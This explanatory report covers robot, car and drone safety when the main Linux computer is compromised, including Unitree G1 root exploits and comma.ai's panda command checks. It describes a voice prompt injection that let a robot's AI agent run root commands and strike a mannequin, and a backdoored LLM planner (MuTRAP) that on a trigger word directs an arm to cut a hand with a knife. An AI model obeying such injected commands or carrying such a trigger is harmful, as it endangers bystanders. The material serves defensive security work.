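# Protecting robots, cars and drones when their main computer is compromised

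## The computers inside a robot, car or drone

Robots, self-driving cars and drones each contain several computers. The main computer is a powerful processor that runs the machine's AI, its networking and a general-purpose operating system such as Linux or Android. Smaller computers do narrower jobs, such as keeping a drone level or holding a motor at a set speed. The main computer's commands ultimately move something heavy or fast, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to move the machine as well as steal its data. Engineers can limit the damage in several ways, most of which rely on a small trusted controller that the main computer cannot tamper with and that has final control over the motors.

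### One command, from camera to propeller

A drone inspecting a bridge gets perhaps 30 pictures a second from its camera and five or ten positions a second from its satellite receiver. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration, produce a thousand or more readings a second. The pictures go to the main computer, where a neural network picks out the bridge and a planning program chooses the next point to fly to. This layer runs between a few times and a few dozen times a second and outputs only a waypoint, or a desired speed and heading.

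The waypoint then goes to a real-time controller, a small computer whose program must finish each round of work before a fixed deadline. On a drone this is the autopilot. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes the usual split, in which a "companion computer" (the main computer) or a ground station sends waypoints and an autopilot program such as the open-source ArduPilot keeps the aircraft stable. On a multicopter, ArduPilot normally runs its main loop about 400 times a second. Each time, it reads the gyroscopes, compares the drone's tilt with the tilt needed to move towards the waypoint, and works out how hard each motor should push. The motor drives, the circuits that supply the motors with current, turn those numbers into electrical pulses, typically tens of thousands a second. The last stage is the actuators, the parts that produce motion or force. On a drone these are the motors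 with their propellers, and in a car they include the brakes and the steering drive.

The rates differ because a delay has different physical consequences in each loop. A quadcopter without correction tips over in well under a second, so the loop that keeps it upright cannot wait for a network or a busy processor, whereas a waypoint that arrives a fifth of a second late usually does no harm. Radio links are unreliable anyway, as Habeeb and Chen point out, so drones already prioritize fresh sensor readings over the timing of incoming messages.

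Cars follow much the same pattern. The main computer turns camera and radar data into a desired steering angle and acceleration, and sends these to the steering and brake control units, often 50 to 100 times a second. In many cars, the messages travel over a CAN bus, which is shared wiring that carries short messages between control units. Walking robots fit this pattern less well. In many of them, the neural network that chooses the joint angles also keeps the robot balanced, and the joint drives only hold the angles they receive. Such a robot loses its balance if its main computer is cut off.

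This layering does not protect the machine by itself. An autopilot that accepts every waypoint will follow one that leads into a bridge. Protection also depends on which computer each sensor reports to. If the real-time controller gets all its information about obstacles from the main computer, it has no other obstacle data to check a false report against.

### Why the AI runs on Linux

A small real-time operating system would be much easier to trust, and the autopilot often runs on one, but the AI seldom does. Neural networks need graphics processors or similar accelerators, whose makers supply drivers (the programs that operate a piece of hardware) mainly for large operating systems. Cameras, radios and storage also need drivers. The AI software is built on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which depend on many libraries from other developers. Customers also want other features,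 among which Habeeb and Chen mention live video, voice recognition and remote operation over the internet.

All of this enlarges the attack surface. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) observe that developers wrote the AI frameworks without the programming practices usual for safety-critical or secure software. They also note that accelerators and frameworks are designed for good average speed, with little attention to the worst case. The delay before a neural network's answer therefore varies widely, and a control loop that receives its inputs late can become unstable.

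A barrier does not always separate the main computer from the internet. Habeeb and Chen cite several security analyses reporting that Tesla's Autopilot computer connects directly to an Ethernet switch with internet access.

### The Linux flaws of 2026

An intruder on such a system usually wants root access, which is full administrative control of the operating system. Someone with root access can read and change nearly any file, start or stop any program, and often alter the kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory and hardware.

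In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence that the Linux kernel still has many openings for attackers. The company's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule it should obey. Automated tests tend to miss these bugs because they often cause no crash. Anthropic's Claude models found more than 100 of them in the kernel's eBPF verifier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier first checks whether each one is safe. If the verifier wrongly approves an unsafe program, that program runs in the most privileged part of the system. One of the flaws dated from 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.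 The kernel's maintainers have patched that flaw, received reports of the others and are issuing fixes.

Anthropic also tested the models on 21 old, already repaired bugs in four other programs, giving them the source code but no hint of which rule the code broke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of that gain comes from memory, because the newer models could recall many of the older bugs from training. But on the nine bugs that no model recognized, the score still rose from zero to five, Help Net Security notes. That is a small sample, but the improvement is clear.

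A local flaw helps only an intruder who can already run a program on the machine. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) includes an attack on Linux that works over a network and requires no action by any user. According to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*, the attack lets an intruder run commands as root without a password on servers that accept Multipath TCP, an extension that spreads one connection across several network routes. Many robots probably don't accept such connections, so the attack wouldn't work on them. The same team also found other flaws in the kernel's networking code that allow an attacker to run code remotely. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes another remotely exploitable flaw, in the kernel's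 file-sharing code, that a researcher at Anthropic found with Claude. That flaw had been there since 2003.

One could take all this as good news. Maintainers can fix a flaw once they know of it, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They may well be right about servers and browsers. For a robot that has to be safe this year, there are reasons to plan for the opposite:

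- Review does not use up the bugs. Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll* tells of a kernel flaw that gave any local user root access on Linux and Android. Anthropic's Mythos model had examined that very stretch of code and found a related flaw, but missed this one. A human researcher, Jaeyoung Chung, caught it.
- Discoveries no longer stay private for long. Linux's reporting rules now treat any bug that someone finds with AI as public from the start, on the premise that several researchers tend to find the same one within a day, according to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.
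- Repairs for robots lag. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws in December 2026. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives its first results: 127 of 255 robot-specific entries had confirmed evidence of a fix, against 90% for AI software. Some of the rest may have fixes that nobody recorded.

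An attacker also may not need a kernel flaw. Of the 1,134 entries the group assessed, 897 allow an attack over a network or from nearby, and 167 of the 255 robot-specific ones require neither a login nor any action by the user. A researcher gained root access to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, from Bluetooth range without a password. Designers who rely on a secure kernel therefore also rely on secure wireless setup, cloud accounts and factory settings.

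The trusted computing base of a protection is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Suppose a program on a delivery robot's main computer caps its speed at walking pace. The trusted computing base of that cap includes the kernel, the drivers and every other program with root access, which together may come to millions of lines of code. If a separate chip enforces the same cap with a program of a few thousand lines, the trusted computing base shrinks to that program, the chip, the speed sensor, the wiring to the motors and anything that can reprogram the chip.

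Small code is easier to check, and checking takes less effort than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude mathematically proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Small, trusted code can still have flaws. The December findings included a bug in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that decides whether firmware (the program stored in a chip or device that controls its basic operation) is genuine. The bug could let the chip run unverified firmware. Caliptra's developers have since fixed it.

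### A fault, a misled model and an intruder

The main computer can go wrong in three quite different ways, and a defence that handles one may be useless against another.

The first is an accidental fault. A program crashes, a bit in memory flips, or the graphics processor takes too long to process an image. The main computer's output may stop, freeze at its last value or become nonsense. These failures can injure people, but nobody directs them, and they usually leave traces such as a missing message or an error in the log.

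When an AI model is misled, by contrast, every program still runs as its developers wrote it, but the model's output is wrong. This can happen by accident, and Nesti and colleagues give the example of objects that were absent from the training data. An opponent can also cause it with a printed patch or a specially shaped object that makes a neural network report something false with high confidence. Such an opponent controls what the camera sees and can influence the machine only through the network's output. The software around the network remains intact, so a speed cap on the same computer still works and the log still accurately records the pictures and commands.

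An attacker with root access does not have those limits. The attacker whom Habeeb and Chen assume can block messages, alter or delete files, decide which program runs when, and read or write any memory that the hardware does not specifically protect. Such an attacker can kill the control program, or make the operating system answer a program's requests slightly late, which delays a critical response while everything appears to work. On a moving machine, the attacker can send any command the wiring will carry at any time, switch off the speed cap, and write a log that shows an uneventful trip. A random fault might conceivably produce a harmful command once, but an attacker can wait to send it until somebody is standing in front of the machine.

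A misled model may also become an intruder. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, at a user's direction, worked out for itself how to gain higher privileges on Linux. If the AI on a robot can write and run its own programs well enough, misleading it could be a first step to root access. It seems prudent to count such a model among the possible intruders.

### Chance and opponents

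Safety engineering grew up around random faults. Its basic tool is an estimate of how often parts fail, and its basic remedy is a second part. Suppose each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and either one can stop the machine. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or 1 in 100 million. Security engineering starts from an opponent who looks for the weak point and tries again after each failure, and under that assumption the multiplication breaks down. The general formula is P(A) × P(B given A). If both computers run the same version of Linux and the attacker can reach both, the method that opened the first will very probably open the second, and P(B given A) is close to 1. The spare computer then adds almost nothing. Even P(A) loses its meaning as a failure rate, since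 it now depends on whether someone has found a flaw and wants to use it.

Ordinary safety devices have the same gap. A watchdog timer restarts a computer when a regular "still running" signal stops. It handles crashes well, but an intruder can keep sending the signal. A checksum, a short number calculated from a message, reveals whether electrical noise has changed the message in transit, but an attacker can calculate a matching checksum for a false message. The receiver needs cryptography to detect that forgery, with a secret key that the attacker does not have. A key stored on the main computer offers little protection once an intruder has root access there.

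A safety controller is a small trusted controller that can limit, replace or stop the main computer's commands. Many machines already have one for ordinary safety. It may not work against an intruder if, for example, the main computer can rewrite the controller's program, supply its sensor readings or command the motors directly. Failure-rate calculations leave out these possibilities.

The controller also needs a safe state, the condition to which it brings the machine when it withdraws normal control, such as stopped for a delivery robot or landed for a drone. An opponent may want the machine to enter that state at a bad moment, so a designer who considers attacks as well as faults cannot count every arrival there as a success. If the safety controller stops a car without warning in the fast lane of a motorway, the driver behind may hit it.

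## From control of the main computer to physical harm

Root access lets an intruder change what software does, but this hurts someone only if a motor, brake or propeller then does the wrong thing or fails to act in time. An intruder can cause this in four ways: commanding dangerous motion, withholding or delaying the control that keeps a machine stable, disabling its limits and stop functions, or locking out its operator. Many attacks combine several of these.

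### Four routes to harm

Commanding motion is the most direct route. Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its main computer suddenly orders a turn. A driver needs about 1.5 seconds to notice and respond. In that time the car travels

30 m/s × 1.5 s = 45 m.

It also moves sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which tyres on a dry road can easily deliver, the car shifts by

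½ × 3 m/s² × (1.5 s)² ≈ 3.4 m,

nearly the width of a motorway lane. The car may therefore be in the next lane before the driver's hands begin to correct it. The 1.5 seconds also assumes an attentive driver, and someone who has left the driving to the computer may need much longer. A human on standby can catch a slow drift but is a poor defence against a sudden swerve.

Withholding control can injure people without a single false command. A standing humanoid robot with stiff joints behaves roughly like a pencil balanced on its point. If nothing corrects it, a small initial lean θ₀ grows as

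θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g),

where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.8 m/s². For h = 0.7 m, τ is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of one degree grows to about 3 degrees after half a second and to about 21 degrees after a full second, by which point the robot is probably past saving. An attacker who pauses the balance program for one second can therefore bring the machine down on whoever is next to it. Cars are more forgiving on a straight road, but much less so on a bend.

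The third route, disabling limits and stop functions, causes harm only later, when a person relies on the disabled function. A speed cap, a collision check or a stop button in a phone app is often implemented only in software, which someone with root access can delete. Physical controls can fail in the same way if they depend on software, as two researchers showed in 2015 with the brakes of a slow-moving Jeep.

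An attacker can also lock out the operator, who would normally press stop or take over by remote control on seeing a robot head for a bystander. With that link cut, an ordinary mistake by the robot can become an accident. Lock-outs also have the clearest criminal motive. The security firm IOActive (2026) points out that attackers could use robot downtime for extortion, since a warehouse of stopped machines costs its owner money every hour.

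### Inside the Unitree G1

The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is probably the best-documented example. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the robot-security company Alias Robotics explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers study Unitree's robots mainly because they are on sale and affordable. The long list of published flaws in these robots is therefore weak evidence of how Unitree compares with makers whose robots nobody has studied.

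In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1. Its main board carries a Rockchip RK3588, a general-purpose chip with eight processor cores. The chip runs Ubuntu 20.04, a common version of Linux, with a modified kernel that shortens delays but does not guarantee that a program will meet its deadline.

A master program on this computer starts 22 services. The main one for movement, ai_sport, was using about one and a half processor cores when Mayoral-Vilches measured it. Another, state_estimator, estimates the robot's own motion, which a balance controller needs. A third switches between modes of movement, and two more handle the arms. The voice assistant, chatbot, Bluetooth setup, video link and software updater all run on the same Linux system. An attacker who gains root access through a flaw in the chatbot can therefore also reach the program that keeps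 the robot upright.

Mayoral-Vilches also found middleware (software that carries messages between programs) that had been out of support since May 2023. He still considers the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. Much of the effort went into encrypting configuration files, but one encryption layer used the same key on every G1. Encrypting the files also offers little protection against an intruder with root access on the running robot, because the system has to decrypt them to use them.

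### UniPwn and UniBLEed

On 20 September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. It gave anyone within Bluetooth range root access to Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The connection was encrypted, but every unit had the same keys, as *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports for the G1.

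The attack program that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted the robot. Restarting a humanoid that is standing without support may still be dangerous, because its balance program stops too. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also plant a program that starts with the robot, sends out its data and blocks new firmware. Blocking firmware would also keep the owner from installing a fix. He and Finisterre said that an infected robot could find and infect others by itself, though their published program did not do this.

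The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. The robots were already in use, and Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing.

Eleven months later, on 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, two separate ways to gain root access on the G1 EDU, a version of the robot that Unitree lists as its own model. Both give root access to the computer Laflamme calls the Locomotion PC. It controls the motors, camera and speaker, so root access there amounts to control of the whole robot, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

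One attack goes through the chatbot service from the robot's local network and needs no login. The other starts over Bluetooth, without pairing. According to Modern Robotics, the Bluetooth attack depended on Unitree's cloud service, which did not check ownership, so anyone with a Unitree account could obtain the secret key to somebody else's robot. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates this attack 7.7 out of 10 for severity and lists all firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

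Laflamme also tested the spread from robot to robot, which Makris and Finisterre had only described. The test was limited to two G1s in the same room, one of which was hijacked and attacked the other. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, rightly calls the real-world reach of such a chain reaction unclear. An attack that spread once between two nearby robots is little evidence of what would happen in a warehouse, where machines move in and out of range and may run different firmware.

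This time Unitree cooperated, and Laflamme praised its security team. In July 2026 the company added the missing ownership check to its cloud service, which blocked the exact sequence Laflamme had used, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). An attacker now needs an account linked to the particular robot, or a key obtained earlier. According to Modern Robotics, firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. Owners who have not installed it are relying on the cloud fix, which does not stop attackers who already have a key.

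### From a spoken sentence to a punch

Misleading an AI model can help an attacker gain root access, and at least one team has done this on a robot. The technique is prompt injection, in which someone gives an AI model text or speech that it wrongly treats as an instruction. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao of the security firm Darknavy presented their attack in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. Qu says in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a single spoken or typed sentence to the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid was enough to run commands as root.

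According to heise's *39C3*, the G1 uses OpenAI's ChatGPT model to turn speech into actions. Letting a voice assistant run commands with full administrative rights was probably a more basic mistake than any weakness in the model's training, because once the model complied, the attacker had no other protection to get past. Better training might still have made the model harder to fool.

The team combined this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, and Qu says this gave them a path to complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. If so, an attacker could be almost anywhere and might reach a whole fleet at once, whereas a Bluetooth attack has to spread from one machine to the next. Household robots have had a similar problem. Modern Robotics reports that a researcher found that a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum cleaner could be used to send commands to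 others in the same cloud region. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, has since fixed this.

Xiao worked on the motion software. Unitree sells a cheaper G1, the Air, whose software blocks some of the more complex movements. Xiao and his colleagues took two weeks to get through the code that disguised these restrictions, and then removed them. In a recorded demonstration, the modified robot threw hard, aimed punches at a test dummy whenever it heard a codeword. The restrictions were meant to separate the cheaper model from the more expensive one, not to provide safety, but a safety limit stored in the same place could be removed the same way.

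The talk also covered an attack that needs no root access. The G1's handheld radio controller sends commands without encryption and with very weak authentication, which allowed the team to take over a robot. According to heise, Unitree told the team it could fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware. The researchers estimated that the company had already sold more than 50,000 G1s.

Qu and Xu had shown an earlier version of the voice attack in autumn 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. They exploited a flaw in the built-in AI agent of a Unitree humanoid priced at about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), according to Fanatical Futurist's *cascading chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Within minutes, they used the hijacked robot to take over a second one. On a hostile command, the robot walked up to a mannequin on the stage and struck it, according to Slashdot's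 *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reports that Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Because the lock-out came before the dangerous command, no one could use the regular controller to stop the robot.

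### Between the locomotion computer and the motors

Xiao told Qiao that an attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Public sources do not show that the G1 has any limit on its motors that works independently of the locomotion computer.

Several findings suggest that it has none, or at least none that would protect a bystander. In the G1 that Mayoral-Vilches took apart, the motor-driver circuitry sits on the main board, and his description of that board mentions no separate safety controller. CMU's *System Interface* (2026), from a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, describes software that sends low-level commands to a G1 and sets its motor gains. A gain determines how hard a joint pushes towards its target. The usual rule on walking robots is

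torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) + Kd × (target speed − actual speed),

where Kp and Kd are the gains. Suppose Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian and a stationary elbow is half a radian (about 29 degrees) from its target, with a target speed of zero. The joint then pushes with 50 newton-metres, which at a hand 30 cm away is about 170 newtons, roughly the weight of a 17 kg load. Doubling Kp doubles the force, up to whatever the motor can deliver. A program that can set both targets and gains has nearly full control over how hard the robot hits.

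The G1's gentle stop, called damping mode, also depends on software. In this mode the joints resist movement, so the robot sinks rather than drops. According to the robotics wiki page *unitree g1*, programs request it from the high-level motion control service. An intruder with root access could presumably disable that service or make it ignore the request. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, says root access allows an intruder to disable collision detection "and other safety checks" on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

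None of this proves that there is no limit. Joint drives commonly have their own small processors that cap current and temperature, and these would not show up in photographs of a main board or a list of Linux services. But such caps protect the motor, and they have to allow the fast, forceful movements that keep a humanoid upright, which are also fast and forceful enough for a punch.

The punches don't show whether the drives enforce their own limits either, because they may well have stayed within the joints' normal range. A better test would be to gain root access, command a joint to exceed its rated speed or torque, and check whether the drive prevents it. Nobody appears to have published such a test on the G1. Until somebody does, or Unitree documents an independent limit, it seems wise to assume that anyone who controls the locomotion computer can use the robot's full strength.

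### The knife test at IROS 2026

A different kind of attack made news in October 2026 at IROS, a large robotics conference. In *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a hacked robot attacked a toy hand with a toy knife. The robot was a single industrial arm on a wheeled base, although Koetsier (2026) reported the attack under the title *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*.

The robot arm followed plans from a large language model, which turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the model runs on a central server that the attacker cannot alter. Each robot adds its own small set of numbers, which steer the model towards that robot's job. The attacker corrupts only those numbers, without breaking into the operating system, by supplying bad training examples or getting access to the training process. In most of the experiments,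 one training example in ten was poisoned.

The corrupted planner behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger word. In the physical demonstration, the request was to serve an apple, followed by the trigger. The planner correctly had the robot arm put the apple on a cutting board, but then had the arm find the knife, grasp it and cut the hand.

Across seven language models, the trigger produced the full malicious plan in 97 to 100% of tests. Without it, the plans contained no harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably miss the problem. These figures cover only written plans. The physical robot showed that a machine can carry out such a plan, but one staged run with toys is not enough to estimate how often a real kitchen robot would succeed.

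An attacker with root access could reach the same result by replacing the AI models on board, which Laflamme lists among the things root access permits on the G1. The *MuTRAP* attack matters here mainly because it works even when every program and permission on the robot is intact. A separate chip that caps speed and force might not stop it, since a slow cut can stay below both caps.

### An emergency stop on the attacker's network

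The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics is a rugged four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, reported three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and issue its emergency-stop command, all without logging in. With a modified app, an attacker could also join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still in control.

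The remaining flaw could let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator, send commands in the operator's place and keep the operator from regaining control. INCIBE listed no solution and no known exploitation for any of the three flaws.

These attacks require no root access, and they expose a weakness in the emergency stop. If the stop command travels over the same network as the steering commands, whoever controls that network can trigger the stop at a bad moment or, very probably, block the operator's stop command. A button on the robot that cuts motor power through its own wiring would not depend on the network, but the operator would have to get within reach of a moving machine to press it. INCIBE does not say whether the Vision 60 has such a button.

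The agency had reported similar problems nine months earlier. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes an older version of the robot that accepted commands from any device imitating its control tablet. Operators can reach the robot over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, and an attacker using the mobile network might not need to be nearby.

### Demonstrations, records and injuries

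The Robotic Hacking Community judged that 81 of the 255 robot-specific records in its database, or 32%, could have serious effects on physical safety. Modern Robotics reports the group's caution that this figure is its own assessment and does not count proven attacks.

There are other reasons to treat the number with caution. A vulnerability in a robot with tens of thousands of owners can count the same as one in a rare research machine. Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the classification, and "could have serious effects" leaves much room for judgement. The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and the group's profile on the hacking-contest site CTFtime names VicOne researchers as organizers of its conference events. The firm has a commercial interest in robot security, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

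The punches, the knife stroke and the charge at a reporter were demonstrations by researchers. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid security and wrote that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids. The later disclosures described here don't change that. No public source appears to document an injury from a real attack on a robot of this kind.

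Robots have hurt people by accident, however. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a G1 imitating human movements kicked an engineer. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot injured the foot of a person at his company, and that a four-legged robot slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Nobody has described any of these incidents as an attack, but they show that a robot can injure someone without a special weapon or unusual strength.

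An attack could in principle be mistaken for such an accident, because an intruder with root access can rewrite the log that investigators would consult. There is no sign that this has happened. The lack of cases is more likely because few of these robots work among strangers yet, and because criminals can usually earn more from stolen data or a ransom than from physically hurting someone.

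## A separate microcontroller that checks every command

Anyone who controls the G1's locomotion computer can probably drive its motors at will, because there seems to be no independent limit between the computer and the motors. The simplest remedy is to add one. The designer removes every direct connection between the main computer and the actuators and routes all commands through a safety microcontroller, a safety controller on its own simple chip with its own memory and program. The chip passes each command on, reduces it to a permitted value, or drops it.

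If an intruder with root access orders a delivery robot with a speed cap of 1.5 m/s to go 6 m/s, the microcontroller will every time either lower the command to 1.5 m/s or block it. But it can't work out what the right command would be, so a machine that must keep steering or balancing after its main computer fails also needs a backup controller.

### What the chip needs

The chip has to be the only route to the actuators, with no service port that connects directly to the motor drives. It must run its own program, which the main computer cannot rewrite, and read signals such as brake pedal position directly from the sensor or the machine's wiring.

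The microcontroller also needs its own clock, because many limits restrict how fast a command may change. An intruder who controls the clock can make the microcontroller count a hundredth of a second as a full second, so that it allows changes up to a hundred times faster than the limit.

Finally, the chip should send nothing to the actuators until it has a reason to. By the same principle, it should use an allow-list, which blocks every message not explicitly permitted, rather than a list of forbidden messages, because nobody can think of every dangerous message in advance. Sending nothing by default is only sensible on a machine that stays safe without commands, which rules out a drone in the air.

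### openpilot and the panda

A well-documented example is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai. It replaces a car's built-in features for staying in its lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road throughout. Version 0.9.7 supported 291 cars, according to comma.ai's *openpilot docs*. The neural networks run on a Linux-based main computer behind the windscreen, currently the comma four.

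A cable harness connects this device to two of the car's CAN buses and splits one of them, so that openpilot's steering messages can replace the built-in system's. All of openpilot's messages to the car go through the panda, a board built around a microcontroller. The current chip is an STM32H725, according to *Welcome to panda*, comma.ai's introduction to the board's code. The safety rules for each make of car come from comma.ai's *opendbc*, a software library for reading a car's sensors and sending it steering, brake and accelerator commands.

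A later copy of the *opendbc* introduction says that the panda powers up in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing on the CAN buses. Software on the main computer must then select a safety mode, normally the one written for that make of car. Developers also have a mode that lets every message through, but the release firmware disables it, so anyone who wants it has to build and install their own firmware.

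Even after a mode is selected, the panda blocks openpilot's control messages while a variable called "controls allowed" is false. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post, explains that the variable becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake pedal must always make it false immediately.

In *openpilot Safety*, an early safety document, pressing the accelerator or the brake ended openpilot's control. The later blog post mentions a setting that lets the driver accelerate without switching openpilot off, as some carmakers' systems allow. On its current *Safety* page, comma.ai promises an immediate return to manual control only when the driver presses the brake pedal or the cancel button.

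The panda reads the pedals and cruise buttons from the car's own wiring, so an intruder on the main computer cannot just tell the panda that the driver has switched cruise control on. The intruder might instead try to imitate a button press, a case covered by comma.ai's tests for Hyundai cars, *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*. On cars where the built-in cruise control still manages the speed, the panda never lets openpilot send a "set" button press. It passes "resume" only while controls are already allowed, and "cancel" only while cruise control is on. The panda enters the "controls allowed" state only if the driver has recently pressed a button and a message shows that cruise control has just come on. One test tries all eight button codes, with and without the main cruise button, to check that only the right ones count.

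The allow-list can be very narrow. On some Hyundais, openpilot silences the control unit that normally manages the car's speed, and must keep sending a "tester present" diagnostic message to keep it silent. The test requires the panda to pass that message and block a different one sent to the same address. If the silenced unit starts sending control messages again, the panda reports a fault, because two computers would then be commanding the same actuator.

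Limiting the size of steering commands would achieve little without such a list, because some kinds of message are far more dangerous than others. Many cars have a self-parking mode that applies high steering torque (turning force) at low speed. comma.ai forced a Prius into that mode at high speed on a closed airstrip, and one of its engineers expected the car to flip. openpilot uses only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, and the steering unit enforces its own limits on those.

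### The steering check on a Toyota

Toyota's steering messages give torque as a number in the carmaker's own units, positive for one direction and negative for the other. For a positive command T, the panda's test amounts to

T ≤ M,
T ≤ max(T_last, 0) + s,
T ≤ max(T_motor, 0) + e.

Here T_last is the previous command and T_motor is the torque that the steering motor reports. The same rules apply in mirror image to negative commands. On a Toyota Camry, M is 1,500, s is 15 and e is 350, and openpilot sends a command 100 times a second. The check runs like this:

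1. If controls are not allowed, block any command other than zero.
2. If the command is larger than 1,500, block it.
3. If it is more than 15 beyond the last command, block it.
4. If it is more than 350 beyond the motor's measured torque, block it.
5. Otherwise send it to the car and store it as the new last command.

The numbers below are examples of commands that the main computer might send while controls are allowed.

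| Last command | New command | Measured torque | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 615 | 580 | Passes |
| 600 | 700 | 580 | Blocked, because it rises by 100 |
| 1,495 | 1,510 | 1,450 | Blocked, because it exceeds 1,500 |
| 345 | 360 | 0 | Blocked, because it is 360 beyond the motor |
| 600 | 0 | 580 | Passes |

The torque takes 100 messages, or one second, to rise from zero to its maximum. In the last row, it drops to zero at once. The panda limits only how fast the torque can increase, because comma.ai considers it harmless for the computer to stop steering.

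The third limit applies when the motor does not respond. It stops the command at 345, after less than a quarter of a second. Otherwise, the command could climb to 1,500 while the motor stood still, and the wheel would jerk when the motor started working again. If the motor's torque drops suddenly during a large command, the command may come down in steps of 25.

An intruder who sent 1,000 messages a second could raise the torque from zero to 1,500 in a tenth of a second without breaking the per-message limit. The opendbc safety code therefore also uses the panda's own clock to limit how fast the torque grows. On these Toyotas, the torque may grow by at most 450 in each quarter of a second. A flood of messages then needs about three-quarters of a second to reach the maximum, slightly less than normal operation does.

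These limits have changed over time. *openpilot Safety* required the torque on a Toyota to take at least 1.5 seconds to reach its maximum, which corresponds to a step of 10. It also limited braking to 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) and acceleration to 0.15 g (1.5 m/s²). Later code for the same cars permits braking of up to 3.5 m/s² and acceleration of up to 2.0 m/s².

Cars from General Motors have a different rule, which gives way to the driver's hands. If the driver pushes against openpilot with a torque d, in hundredths of a newton-metre, the highest torque openpilot may ask for is

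300 + 4 × (65 − d),

and never more than 300, or 3 newton-metres. A push of 1 newton-metre (d = 100) lowers the ceiling to 160, and a push of 1.4 newton-metres brings it to zero. Most adults can do that with one hand.

### One metre in 0.9 seconds

comma.ai sums up the purpose of the steering limits in *Safety*: the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. For the numbers it refers to two international standards on driver assistance. It calculates that a car at their sideways limit needs 0.9 seconds of full actuation to move one metre to the side. If the acceleration is constant,

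a = 2 × 1 m / (0.9 s)² ≈ 2.5 m/s².

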